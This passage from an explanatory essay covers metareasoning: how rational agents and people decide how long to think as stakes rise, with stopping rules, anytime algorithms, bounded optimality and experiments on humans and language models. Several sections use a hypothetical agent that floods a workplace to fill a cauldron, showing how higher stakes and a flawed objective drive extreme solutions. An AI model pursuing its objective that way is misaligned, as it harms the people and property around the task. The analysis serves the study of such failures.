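Another test concerned a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either congestive heart failure, which doctors treat by removing fluid from the body, or a shortage of blood volume, which they treat by adding fluid. The wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos computed for 115 seconds, by which time it had proved that treating heart failure was the better choice. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, and in response the program made the value of that treatment decay eight times as fast. Waiting 115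 seconds would now reduce the treatment's value by about 60%, up from about 11% at the original rate. Protos stopped after 30 seconds, before it had a proof, and recommended the same treatment.

Stopping early can have a substantial advantage. In a similar case from Horvitz (1990), *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Protos gave its advice after 9 seconds, while the full calculation would have taken 865 seconds. Both led to the same treatment, but the full calculation would have made the patient wait almost 15 minutes. Because of this delay, its value was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome, compared with 0.72 for the quick decision.

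Faster decay can also lead to more thinking. In another of Horvitz's cases, doubling the rate at which one treatment lost its value moved the stopping time from 89 seconds to 113. As a treatment loses value, the doctor needs a higher probability of the disease before choosing it, so the threshold rises. Horvitz and Rutledge found that the threshold sometimes moves along with the narrowing bounds, which leaves the decision unsettled and makes further calculation still look worthwhile. They attributed some of Protos's odd behavior to the fact that it looked only one step ahead. For example, it could keep estimating that the next step would be beneficial while the patient's prospects steadily got worse.

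These cases are demonstrations and offer little guidance on how long doctors should think. Horvitz deliberately assumed higher stakes and faster losses than most medical situations involve, because the available belief networks were too small to challenge the method. Other algorithms could have solved the same networks faster. But any agent that loses value by waiting faces the same tradeoff, whatever the exact figures.

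An agent can ease the tradeoff if it can act while it thinks. *Finding the Time to Think*, a more recent preprint, describes an agent that learns when to react at once and when to plan for several time steps. While it plans, a fast reflex policy chooses its actions. When it finishes, it takes the action it planned. This helps when the reflex policy is good enough to keep the situation from getting worse during planning.

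The reactor-cooling tank from the first section could belong to either type of case. If the reactor will start up next year, the agent can gain a lot from a better plan and loses almost nothing by looking for one. If the reactor is already overheating, the agent should probably start carrying buckets of water rather than look for a better plan.

### When only the losses grow

So far the stakes have multiplied gains and losses alike. In many dangerous situations, only the possible loss grows.

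Suppose an agent has a safe fallback worth 0 and a new option that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. It can run a test that correctly identifies the new option's worth 90% of the time. The agent takes the new option if the test is favorable and keeps the fallback otherwise. After a favorable result, the new option has an expected worth of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This result occurs half the time, so the test is worth 0.4.

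Suppose the bad outcome is worth −100 instead. After a favorable test, the new option's expected value is 0.9 − 10, or −9.1. The agent would keep the fallback whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing, even though far more now depends on whether the new option is good.

Several tests together may still be worth running. Risking a loss of 100 for a gain of 1 requires odds better than 100 to 1 that the new option is good. Two favorable results give odds of 81 to 1, and three give odds of 729 to 1.

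A larger possible loss can lead a rational agent to run more tests or none at all, depending on the price of each test. At a price of 0.2, the agent should run one test if the possible loss is 1 and none if it is 100. At a price of 0.01, it should run about 2.4 tests on average for a loss of 1 and about 4.3 for a loss of 100, because with more to lose it wants much stronger evidence before it takes the new option.

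A larger possible loss can justify only a limited amount of research. In this example, perfect information is worth 1/2 whether the possible loss is 1 or 100. Half the time, the agent would learn that the new option is good and gain 1 by choosing it. The rest of the time, it would keep the fallback, which it could have done without the information. If each test reduces the agent's payoff by c, the expected number of tests therefore cannot exceed 1/(2c), however large the possible loss is.

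A larger gain can also make testing pointless. If the new option is equally likely to be worth 100 or −1, one unfavorable test still leaves it with an expected value of 9.1. The agent would take the option whatever the test showed, so it has no reason to run a single test first.

The result for larger losses depends on the fallback being safe, which it isn't in the cauldron example. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 0 and an empty one is worth −S. This subtracts S from every payoff in the original problem, so the best choice stays the same. Carrying four buckets still leaves a 0.1% chance of the loss, and finding the flood is still worthwhile when S is above about 1,111. A threatened loss gives an agent reason to search if its usual plan might fail to prevent it.

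Higher stakes give the agent reason to be conservative if the loss comes mainly from trying something new. Suppose the objective also counted the destruction of the workshop as a loss of 100 times the value of a full cauldron. A one in 100,000 chance that the water carriers would destroy the workshop would then add an expected loss of 0.001S, more than the 0.0009S they gain. The agent would stay with its four buckets however large S became. An organization that keeps to its routines in a crisis may be acting rationally for the same reason, provided the routines are safer than the alternatives. The agent in Arbital's example doesn't have this reason for caution, because its objective counts only whether the cauldron is full.

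## When to stop an algorithm that keeps improving its answer

Many programs find a rough answer quickly and then keep improving it. For example, a program that plans a delivery round can start with any route that visits every address and then look for changes that shorten it. The driver can leave with the current route at any moment, so somebody has to decide when further improvement is no longer worth the wait.

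*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) gave the name "anytime algorithms" to programs that keep improving their answer. Its example is a robot beside a conveyor belt that has to classify each object before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the available time varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects. A method that always takes ten seconds is useless when the robot has eight. An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever the robot interrupts it, and the answer improves with time in a regular way. The robot can also suspend the work and resume it with almost no overhead. Horvitz developed essentially the same idea under the name "flexible computation". He also wanted a small cut in time to cause only a small loss of quality, and he wanted the answer to approach the best possible one given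 enough time.

Unlike an algorithm that can be stopped at any time, a contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance. Given an hour, it may spend 40 minutes on groundwork and have no answer if interrupted after 30. A programmer can make it interruptible by running it for one minute, then two, then four and so on, always keeping the latest finished answer. If the interruption comes just before the end of the eight-minute run, almost 15 minutes have passed and the answer comes from the four-minute run. Once the first run is over, the latest finished run has always lasted at least a quarter of the total time elapsed.

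### Measuring and using a performance profile

To decide when to stop, an agent needs a forecast of how much its answer will improve. A performance profile is a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of time. To measure one, a programmer runs the algorithm on many typical problems, records the quality of the answer at regular intervals and averages the results. For a route planner, quality might be the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the current one, so the shortest route scores 1. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein write in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that this often takes more than a thousand problems, each solved to completion, and that a programmer must repeat the measurements if the algorithm or the computer changes.

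Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys the problems of controlling systems that contain several such algorithms, including how to divide a fixed amount of time among them. Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* describes Boddy and Dean's solution for a robot courier that must order its deliveries and plan a path between stops. The scheduler works backward from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the procedure whose answer would improve fastest. Boddy and Dean proved that this allocation is the best one when every profile has diminishing returns.

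If one task becomes more important, its profile becomes steeper and the schedule shifts time to that task from the others. If all the tasks become more important in the same proportion, the schedule stays the same, because the same procedure still gains most from each slice of time. Higher stakes can make the robot think longer only if it can delay acting.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that the agent has one task and can act whenever it likes. Let q(t) be the quality of its answer after t minutes, S the stakes, and c the cost of each minute of delay. The agent's total is Sq(t) − ct. If quality is rising at a rate of q′(t) per minute, another moment of computation adds value at a rate of Sq′(t) and uses it up at a rate of c. The agent should therefore continue while Sq′(t) is greater than c and stop when

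S × q′(t) = c

Horvitz and Breese derived this rule for stakes of 1 in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990). If returns diminish throughout, at most one stopping time satisfies the equation, and it is the best one. If progress slows down and then speeds up again, several stopping times may satisfy it, and the agent has to compare their totals.

In one example, quality after t seconds is 1 − exp(−0.1t). The agent should stop after 9.2 seconds if each second of delay costs 0.04, but after only 2.2 seconds if it costs 0.08. Halving the stakes has the same effect as doubling the cost of delay, because only the ratio between them matters. On this curve, each doubling of the stakes adds about 7 seconds to the stopping time.

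### Why the profile matters as much as the stakes

Other curves respond very differently. Two algorithms, each with a delay cost of 0.01 a minute, illustrate this. The fast one has quality 1 − exp(−t) after t minutes. It improves at a rate of exp(−t), so the best stopping time is ln(S/0.01). The slow one starts from zero quality after the first minute and has quality 1 − t^(−1/2) from then on. It improves at a rate of t^(−3/2)/2, so the best stopping time is (S/0.02)^(2/3).

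| Stakes | Fast algorithm: stop after | Quality reached | Slow algorithm: stop after | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 minutes | 0.99 | 14 minutes | 0.73 |
| 10 | 6.9 minutes | 0.999 | 63 minutes | 0.87 |
| 100 | 9.2 minutes | 0.9999 | 292 minutes | 0.94 |

When the stakes rise a hundredfold, the fast algorithm runs twice as long, and its shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by a factor of 100. The slow algorithm runs more than 21 times as long, but its shortfall shrinks by a factor of less than five. An observer therefore can't tell from the length of a search how close the agent has come to a perfect score.

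With some performance profiles, the stakes affect whether an agent should run a procedure but not for how long. Dean and Boddy describe procedures that return nothing until they finish and cannot improve their answer afterwards. If such a procedure takes 30 minutes and each minute subtracts 0.01 from the agent's utility, the agent should run it when a finished answer is worth more than 0.3. The run takes the same 30 minutes whether the answer is worth 1 or 1,000.

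Higher stakes can also justify looking for a better method. Horvitz and Breese considered an agent that can spend time planning how to solve a problem before it starts solving it. Suppose that each minute of planning makes the slow algorithm faster by a tenth of its original speed. At stakes of 1, the agent should then, by their equations, plan for 2.6 minutes and run the algorithm for 12.6. At stakes of 100, it should plan for 116 minutes and run the algorithm for 126. Planning then takes almost half of the total time, up from about a sixth at stakes of 1, and the final quality is 0.97, compared with 0.94 without planning.

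Urgency can change which method is best. In Horvitz's 1987 example, a program estimates a probability for a patient with breathing trouble. It can use repeated simulation, which improves slowly at first but gives better results in the long run, or a simplified model, which improves quickly and then levels off. Simulation is better at first, but when the patient begins to show critical signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes more harmful and the simplified model is better.

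### Watching progress while the program runs

A profile is an average, and an individual problem may be much easier or harder. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, therefore had the agent monitor its progress. Their version of the profile uses the quality of the current answer to give the probability of reaching each level of quality after another interval. The simplest monitor follows the myopic policy, continuing only if the expected improvement from one more interval outweighs the harm from the delay. Hansen and Zilberstein proved that this rule is optimal if checking takes negligible time and if, once another interval is not worthwhile, no later interval will be either. The second condition holds if returns diminish and the harm from each additional interval of delay never falls.

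When the answer barely improves for a while and then improves quickly, this monitor stops too soon, as the myopic agent did in the earlier example. Hansen and Zilberstein's better monitor looks further ahead, using a stored table that lists the best choice for every combination of time and quality.

Svegliato and colleagues tested monitors, which decide when to interrupt an algorithm, on route-planning problems with 50 to 90 stops. Using performance profiles measured on earlier runs, monitors that looked one step ahead lost between 34% and 57% of the achievable value on average, while those that looked further ahead lost between 2% and 4%. Replacing the measured profile with a curve fitted to the progress of the current run reduced the second loss to less than 2%. They also tested their method on a real robot whose planner gradually found paths with a lower chance of hitting obstacles. The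 robot drove dangerously between boxes when the penalty for delay was high, but planned for longer and went around them when it was low.

When stakes are high, mistaking a slow algorithm's profile for a fast one's is worse than the opposite mistake. At stakes of 100, an agent that has the slow algorithm but believes it has the fast one stops after 9 minutes and ends up with about 67, when it could have had 91. An agent that makes the opposite mistake runs the fast algorithm for 292 minutes and ends up with 97, when it could have had almost 100. At stakes of 1, the two mistakes are about equally bad. High stakes therefore give an uncertain agent a further reason to keep going when each minute of delay subtracts a fixed amount from the payoff.

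A profile can also miss an extreme solution. Suppose a search soon finds a plan with a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron, makes no progress for an hour, and then finds the flood plan, which has a 99.99% chance. The extra hour lowers expected utility by 0.6 and the flood plan raises it by 0.0009S, so an agent that knows this profile should continue if S is above about 667. But if every run used to measure the profile ended before the hour was up, the profile shows no further gain and the agent stops however high the stakes are. Its designers would then be safe only because the data didn't include the later gain, which one longer run could reveal.

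### When the score is the wrong measure

Hansen and Zilberstein point out that an agent monitoring an algorithm often cannot directly observe the quality of the current answer. A route of 260 kilometers is nearly perfect if the shortest possible route is 250 and very poor if it is 100, but the agent cannot determine the shortest length until it has solved the problem. It therefore has to estimate quality, perhaps from upper and lower limits on the best possible score.

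A flawed objective causes a different problem, because the agent may go wrong even if it measures its score perfectly. When the agent finds the flood, its score rises just as it would for a good idea, so better monitoring doesn't give it a reason to stop. In the content-recommendation example from the first section, the designer's utility rises and then falls while the system's score keeps rising. The designer wants the search to stop when utility peaks, but higher stakes, as the system measures them, make it search longer and may take it past that point.

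Suppose that quality is the chance of a full cauldron, that every plan above 99.9% floods the room, and that progress follows the curves in the table exactly. With the fast algorithm, the agent stops at 99.9% when the stakes are 10, but at stakes of 100 it searches for 2.3 minutes longer and causes a flood. With the slow algorithm and the same objective, that rise in stakes makes no practical difference, because the agent gets past 99.9% only if the stakes exceed 20 million, after searching for almost two years.

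### Deadlines and language models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave models simulated decisions about whether to accept laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1. The researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. If an answer missed its deadline, the system rejected the sample.

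Over 1,200 decisions without a deadline, the model Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average loss, compared with the best choice, of 0.268 when it answered directly and 0.057 when it reasoned first at the low effort setting. Much of the gain came from identifying cases where no time was left for further work on the sample. Medium and high effort brought no detectable further improvement.

In a second study, the model could only accept or reject, and thinking was better by 0.123 points per decision with a 60-second deadline but by only 0.005 with a 2.1-second deadline. To find out why, Barazandeh and colleagues recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have arrived in time. At the shorter deadline, 45% of the thinking answers would have, and the model had taken longer over the cases where its answer was more valuable. The answers that met the deadline were worth an average of 0.05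 points more than rejection, while the late ones were worth 0.25 points more than rejection.

This makes it unreliable to estimate the gain from thinking by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers. With similar cases grouped, this shortcut predicted a gain of 0.047 per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023, about half the gain from answering directly. A repetition with 300 new decisions confirmed that the shortcut overrates thinking, but not that direct answers were better. For another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers detected neither a benefit from thinking nor an effect of the deadline.

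Delays can get much worse when a computer handles many requests at once. When Barazandeh and colleagues ran the smaller model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%. The processor's total output tripled, but it generated each answer about half as fast.

A model that reasons before it answers resembles Dean and Boddy's procedure that gives no answer until it finishes. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by requesting both a direct answer and a reasoned one, and using the direct answer if the reasoned one was late. On recorded answers, this beat the better of the two modes used alone by 0.008 points per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

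All these decisions were synthetic, and a simple exact calculation would have outperformed every model. The payoffs stayed fixed, so the study does not test whether models think longer when more is at stake. But multiplying the payoffs would not make an answer usable after a hard deadline, and it would not change which mode is better if the price of running the model is negligible.

### Deciding when to start

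The stopping rule assumes that the agent has the whole problem when it begins. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) considers systems that receive information gradually, such as an assistant listening to someone speak. An assistant that starts early has more time but may work on the wrong problem, while one that waits knows more but has less time left. Zhang calls this the information–slack dilemma and proposes judging such systems by on-time quality. This measure equals the answer's quality if the answer arrives by the deadline and zero otherwise, even if the assistant said "let me think" in the meantime.

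Zhang illustrates the dilemma with invented numbers. A program receives a sports report in four parts and has to answer a question about it half a second after the report ends. If the question comes first, the program can keep a simple tally, which takes 1.25 seconds of processing. If the question comes last, a tally would finish too late, so the program can either prepare an index that answers any question, which takes 3.25 seconds, or guess the question in advance. If the guess is right 60% of the time, guessing takes 2.15 seconds on average, including the work of starting again after a wrong guess. The index therefore uses 1.1 more seconds of processing and raises the chance of a correct answer on time from 60% to 100%. It is the better choice if a correct answer on time is worth more than 2.75 seconds of processing.

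## Designing the best program for a limited machine

A stopping rule applies to one decision at a time, but a machine's designers must choose a single program that will make thousands of decisions. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that a theory of limited agents should provide a standard for judging this choice. On their view, whether a well-designed machine thinks harder when more is at stake depends partly on what its designers prepared it for.

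### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards, which a chess computer can illustrate.

A perfectly rational agent takes the action that maximizes expected utility at every moment, given what it has observed. A perfectly rational chess computer would play the best move without delay. Choosing a move takes time, so no real machine can meet this standard except in trivial environments.

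Calculative rationality means eventually producing the move that was best when the computer started calculating. A computer can achieve this by searching every line of play to the end, but the search may take 10^50 times too long, and the computer would lose on time before making its first move.

Metalevel rationality takes time into account. For each move, the computer must find the best combination of computations and action. As the earlier discussion of infinite regress showed, finding that combination also takes time and is often harder than choosing a move.

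Bounded optimality means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. The value of a program is the average utility of everything that happens when the machine runs it, weighted by the probability of each environment it may face. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the machine has a higher value. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, even if nobody knows which one it is.

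Russell and Subramanian use the utility function to state the designer's problem, and the program need not contain any version of it. If designers could pick the best program by what they really want, it would fill the cauldron without flooding the workplace. The danger comes from picking a program by its score on a flawed objective, or from building that objective into a program that searches for high scores.

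### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, and the gaps between letters vary. The machine can run several neural networks, and the larger ones are slower but more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the best network that has finished, or rejects the current letter if none has.

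Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 80% of the time, while a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 99% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 seconds. The quick network alone sorts 72% of letters correctly, and the slow one 69%. A program that runs the quick network and then the slow one sorts 83% correctly.

For some letters, a different program would have done better. If the next letter arrives after 7 seconds, the slow network alone would have finished, but this program has only the quick network's answer. The machine can't know in advance when the next letter will arrive, and any time it spent working out which networks to run would leave less time for reading the address. Its designers can work out the best sequence once, before they switch the machine on. They should therefore judge the program by how it handles all the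 mail.

In a simulation with 40 networks, Russell and Subramanian found that when six letters arrived a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage came from uncertainty about when the next letter would arrive. They proved that a single network is best when the deadline is known, or when each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount.

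### Programs that need only a faster machine

Finding the best program is impractical for most tasks, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some fixed number k, running it on a machine k times as fast gives results at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. The comparison uses each program's worst result at a given level of complexity and must hold for every level above some minimum. The same k must work for every competing program and every such level, so a program whose required speedup grows without limit as problems get more complex does not qualify.

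This resembles the way computer scientists compare algorithms by how quickly their running time grows, ignoring constant factors. Designers can use it to show that a program is basically sound, but not to determine how long it will search in a particular case.

Russell and Subramanian also showed how to build one program that meets this standard under many kinds of time pressure. Like the interruptible contract algorithm in the previous section, it runs a series of programs, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last. If the value of an answer falls steadily with delay, the program needs information about how fast it falls to stop at the right time. The designers therefore give it an "aspiration level", a quality of answer at which it should stop.

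This is a form of Simon's satisficing, but the standard for "good enough" depends on the stakes. With the fast algorithm from the previous section, the right standard is 99% when the stakes are 1 and 99.999% when they are 1,000, so an agent that satisfices may still search for a very long time.

### One grave case in a thousand

Suppose a program will face 1,000 cases. The stakes are 1 in 999 of them and 1,000 in the other. The program uses the same fast algorithm, and delay reduces utility at the same rate, so the best stopping time for stakes of S is again ln(S/0.01) minutes.

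A program that can recognize the grave case should run for 4.6 minutes in ordinary cases and for ln(100,000), or about 11.5 minutes, in the grave one. A program that cannot recognize it must use the same stopping time for all 1,000 cases. The average stakes are 1.999, so it should stop after 5.3 minutes, the best time for stakes of about 2. In the grave case it loses about 5 of a possible 1,000, while the program that recognizes the case loses about 0.1.

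Either program can be bounded-optimal, depending on what the machine can observe. Bounded optimality therefore predicts a much wider search in rare, high-stakes cases only if the machine can observe the stakes and its program is designed to respond to them.

Checking the stakes may itself take time. Recognizing the grave case gains about 6.9 in total over all 1,000 cases, and a delay of 41 seconds per case would cancel that gain. If the check takes longer than that, the designers should leave it out. An imperfect warning would still help. If an alarm goes off in the grave case and in nine ordinary ones, the stakes in those ten cases average about 101, and the program should think for 9.2 minutes in each.

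Suppose, as in the previous section, that every plan above 99.9% floods the room. The algorithm reaches that level after 6.9 minutes. The program that recognizes the grave case floods the room only in that case, so tests on the 999 ordinary cases would not reveal the flood. The other program always stops at 99.5% and never causes a flood.

But a program that can't see the stakes is not always safer. If the grave case had stakes of 10,000, the average would be about 11, and the program should think for 7.0 minutes every time. It would flood the room in all 1,000 cases, including the trivial ones, though its designers would discover this in the first test.

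### Human minds as programs

Psychologists have applied the same standard to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) present a method for explaining behavior as the best use of limited mental resources. They built on earlier work by several groups, including Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015).

A researcher using this method first describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then makes assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and how much time or effort each one takes, and works out which strategy gives the best expected result after a deduction for the time or effort it uses. Next, the researcher compares this strategy with what people actually do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic.

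People do not have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, so people only have to follow them. Like the mail sorter, such a strategy can be the best available and still sometimes fail. When the critics Davis and Marcus pointed to everyday mistakes, Lieder and Griffiths replied that a strategy should be judged by its average performance across the situations to which people are adapted. Even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily or think for too long.

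This defense is weaker for rare, serious decisions because, as Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, people need enough relevant experience to learn a good strategy. Someone who buys two houses in a lifetime gets little practice, so the theory gives less reason to expect a good strategy for buying a house than for choosing groceries.

### A test of human planning

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tested whether people plan as a resource-rational model predicts. Because thinking is hard to observe, they used a task that recorded it as clicks. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in which every stop hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on a stop to reveal its value, but each click meant a three-second wait. Each click represented one computation, and the wait represented the time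 that computation takes.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned an average of 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks. They earned 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. About 81% of their clicks continued a route that already looked best, compared with 52% for random clicking.

The second and third experiments, with almost 600 people between them, changed where the large gains and losses could be. When the large values were at the end of a route and participants could click anywhere, most looked at the end first. When the large values came early, they started there. No simple rule, such as always following the most promising route, predicted behavior well in every setting. In seven of the eight settings across all four experiments, the resource-rational model predicted people's clicks better than combinations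 of familiar rules of thumb did.

The participants knew the range of possible values and got immediate feedback over many rounds, advantages that people often lack in life. The study is also better evidence about what people choose to examine than about whether they think longer when the stakes rise, because it did not vary the stakes while keeping everything else the same.

### Why a hurried mind should think about extremes

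People in the planning study looked first where the largest gains and losses might be. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) gives a mathematical reason for a similar habit. The paper considers a mind that evaluates an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes.

One of their examples is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Playing has a 5/6 chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a 1/6 chance of death, worth minus one billion. A mind that imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability may think only of the thrill. It would need to imagine 51 outcomes to be at least 99.99% sure of refusing to play. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, it would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes for an even chance of thinking of the disaster.

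Lieder and colleagues propose that the mind imagines each outcome with a frequency proportional to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from a typical value. It then partly corrects its estimate by giving less weight to the outcomes it imagines too often. In Russian roulette, the first outcome it imagines is almost certainly death. Because the mind imagines so few outcomes, the correction is incomplete, and it judges the game about six times as bad as it is. But it makes the right choice after one step of thinking. The method's estimates are biased, but they vary much less from one occasion to the next.

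To test a prediction of this theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was, then excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. Murder is also far rarer than headaches and gets more news coverage, so this experiment alone cannot establish that extremity causes the error, but Lieder and colleagues cite other experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally common moderate ones.

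### Extreme outcomes and extreme solutions

Thinking about extreme outcomes is different from choosing an extreme solution. An extreme outcome is a possible result of an option, such as death in Russian roulette, while an extreme solution is itself an option, such as flooding the room. Imagining death leads a person to refuse the game, which is the ordinary choice.

The habit can affect how an agent chooses among the plans it has thought of, but it does not add new ones. Suppose the agent in the cauldron example has thought of both the four buckets, which fail one time in 1,000, and the self-replicating water carriers, which fail one time in 10,000. If it imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, both plans will succeed in almost every case, so after imagining a few cases it will probably have no reason to prefer either.

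Lieder and colleagues derived a version of their method for choosing between two options. It concentrates on cases where the options lead to very different results, which here means cases where one plan works and the other fails. If the plans fail independently, the buckets fail in about ten out of eleven such cases, so an agent using this method would choose the flood about ten times out of eleven after imagining a single case. The agent would still need a way to bring the right cases to mind, which is harder for a plan that nobody has tried.

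The agent's objective determines which outcomes count as extreme, so an agent scored only on the cauldron has no reason to consider a ruined workplace.

### Can any behavior be made to look optimal?

A common objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing the right assumptions about people's limits. The researcher can assume that somebody who buys the first house they see finds viewings very tiring, and that somebody who views fifty hardly minds them. Bates, Sims and Jacobs, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, complained that researchers assume limited time in one area, limited memory in another and limited attention in a third. They warned that this may lead to "just-so" theorizing, and proposed using a single limit in every area: how much information the mind can carry.

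Lieder and Griffiths replied that the limits differ, since a shortage of time is not the same as a shortage of memory. They also argued that the limits are real properties of the brain, so researchers should, where possible, measure them independently of the behavior they want to explain. Where researchers have to estimate a cost from that behavior, they should judge the model by whether it predicts something else. Lieder and Griffiths admitted that mental costs are still difficult to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. They described the assumption of optimality as a way of generating hypotheses and said they were not trying to prove that people are rational.

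In the planning study, participants tended to explore routes forward from the start, even where the model showed no benefit in doing so. Callaway and colleagues suggested that thinking in any other order takes extra effort, which is the kind of added assumption that critics distrust. But they then gave 93 people a new task, planning a road trip with cheap hotels. The same tendency appeared, and people departed from it more often when doing so was more useful. The researchers also tested each model on choices they had not used to fit it, which makes it harder for a model to succeed just because it is flexible enough to fit any data.

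The prediction about stakes is less exposed to the objection than most. As proved earlier, scaling up all the payoffs cannot reduce the expected amount of thinking, whatever the cost of thinking, as long as that cost stays fixed. An experimenter can therefore test the prediction without knowing the cost, by raising the payoffs and seeing whether people think less. If they do, a defender could still say that high stakes make thinking more stressful, or that people are following a habit that suits ordinary life, but would need separate evidence for either explanation.

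## Whether people think and search more when more is at stake

Many researchers have tested whether people think for longer when an experiment offers higher payoffs. People usually do, but their thinking time tends to rise much less than the payoffs, and their decisions often get no better.

These experiments can measure how much time people spend, how much they examine (such as the number of options or samples), and how good their decisions are. The theory predicts only that a rational agent will not compute less, on average, as the stakes rise and the cost of computation stays the same. The argument that high stakes lead to extreme solutions also requires the extra thinking to bring in new candidates and the agent to end up with a higher-scoring choice. Most experiments measure time and decision quality, but few measure how widely people search.

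### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on four kinds of question that people often get wrong. Questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test have an obvious but mistaken answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Base-rate questions ask, for instance, how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer if only 1% of women her age have it. The right answer was about 8%, and most people guess far too high. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the other side". Anchoring questions ask for an estimate just after people have seen an irrelevant number.

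Each student answered two questions of one kind with no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer to one of them. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings. The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month.

With the larger bonus, students took 39% longer on average. The table compares the two bonuses and leaves out anchoring, which has no simple score. The base-rate and card questions each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

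| Task | Extra time with the larger bonus | Correct with the smaller bonus | Change with the larger bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card selection, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card selection, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the abstract questions, but not a moderate gain on the intuitive ones. Even with a month's income at stake, students got 40% to 90% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. With the larger bonus, they took 24% longer on the anchoring questions, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much. With either bonus, those who had seen a number around 80 gave answers about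 30 higher than those who had seen one around 20.

Experts overestimated how much the bonuses would improve performance. Enke and colleagues showed the results without a bonus to 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who knew experimental economics, and asked them to predict the results with each bonus. On average, they expected the smaller bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the larger one by another 25%. They also overestimated how much longer participants would take, predicting that time spent would rise by about 25% with the smaller bonus and another 40% to 60% with the larger one.

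The smaller bonus hardly changed response times compared with no bonus. A rational agent could behave this way, since the best amount of thinking may stay the same over a wide range of stakes before it rises. However, the students always answered the no-bonus questions first, so the order may have affected this comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the students thought for long enough with the larger bonus. An extra minute on a question was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. If the extra minute caused that rise, it was worth 65 shillings with the larger bonus, given that each question had a 50% chance of being the one that counted. A student who earns the median income in 160 hours of work a month makes about 1.25 shillings a minute. By this estimate, another minute of thought was worth about 50 times what the student could earn in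 that time with the larger bonus, and about half as much as those earnings with the smaller one. Yet no student used all 100 available minutes.

The estimate may be too high, since the students who took longer may also have been more able, and the last minute of thinking may help less than the average minute. The students may also have found thinking unpleasant or seen no use in it. They were confident in their answers. Their average confidence ratings for the four kinds of question ranged from 4.6 to 6.2 out of 7, and the size of the bonus barely changed these ratings. Further thought seems to have no value to someone who is sure of a wrong answer, however large the bonus.

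Enke and colleagues see their anchoring result as evidence against a resource-rational model by Lieder and others, in which people move further from the irrelevant number when accuracy pays more. More generally, they argue that the small effect of incentives casts doubt on theories that explain such biases as a sensible way to save effort. Their results are still consistent with the basic prediction about stakes, because people thought for longer when accuracy paid more.

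### Why longer thinking helps in some tasks

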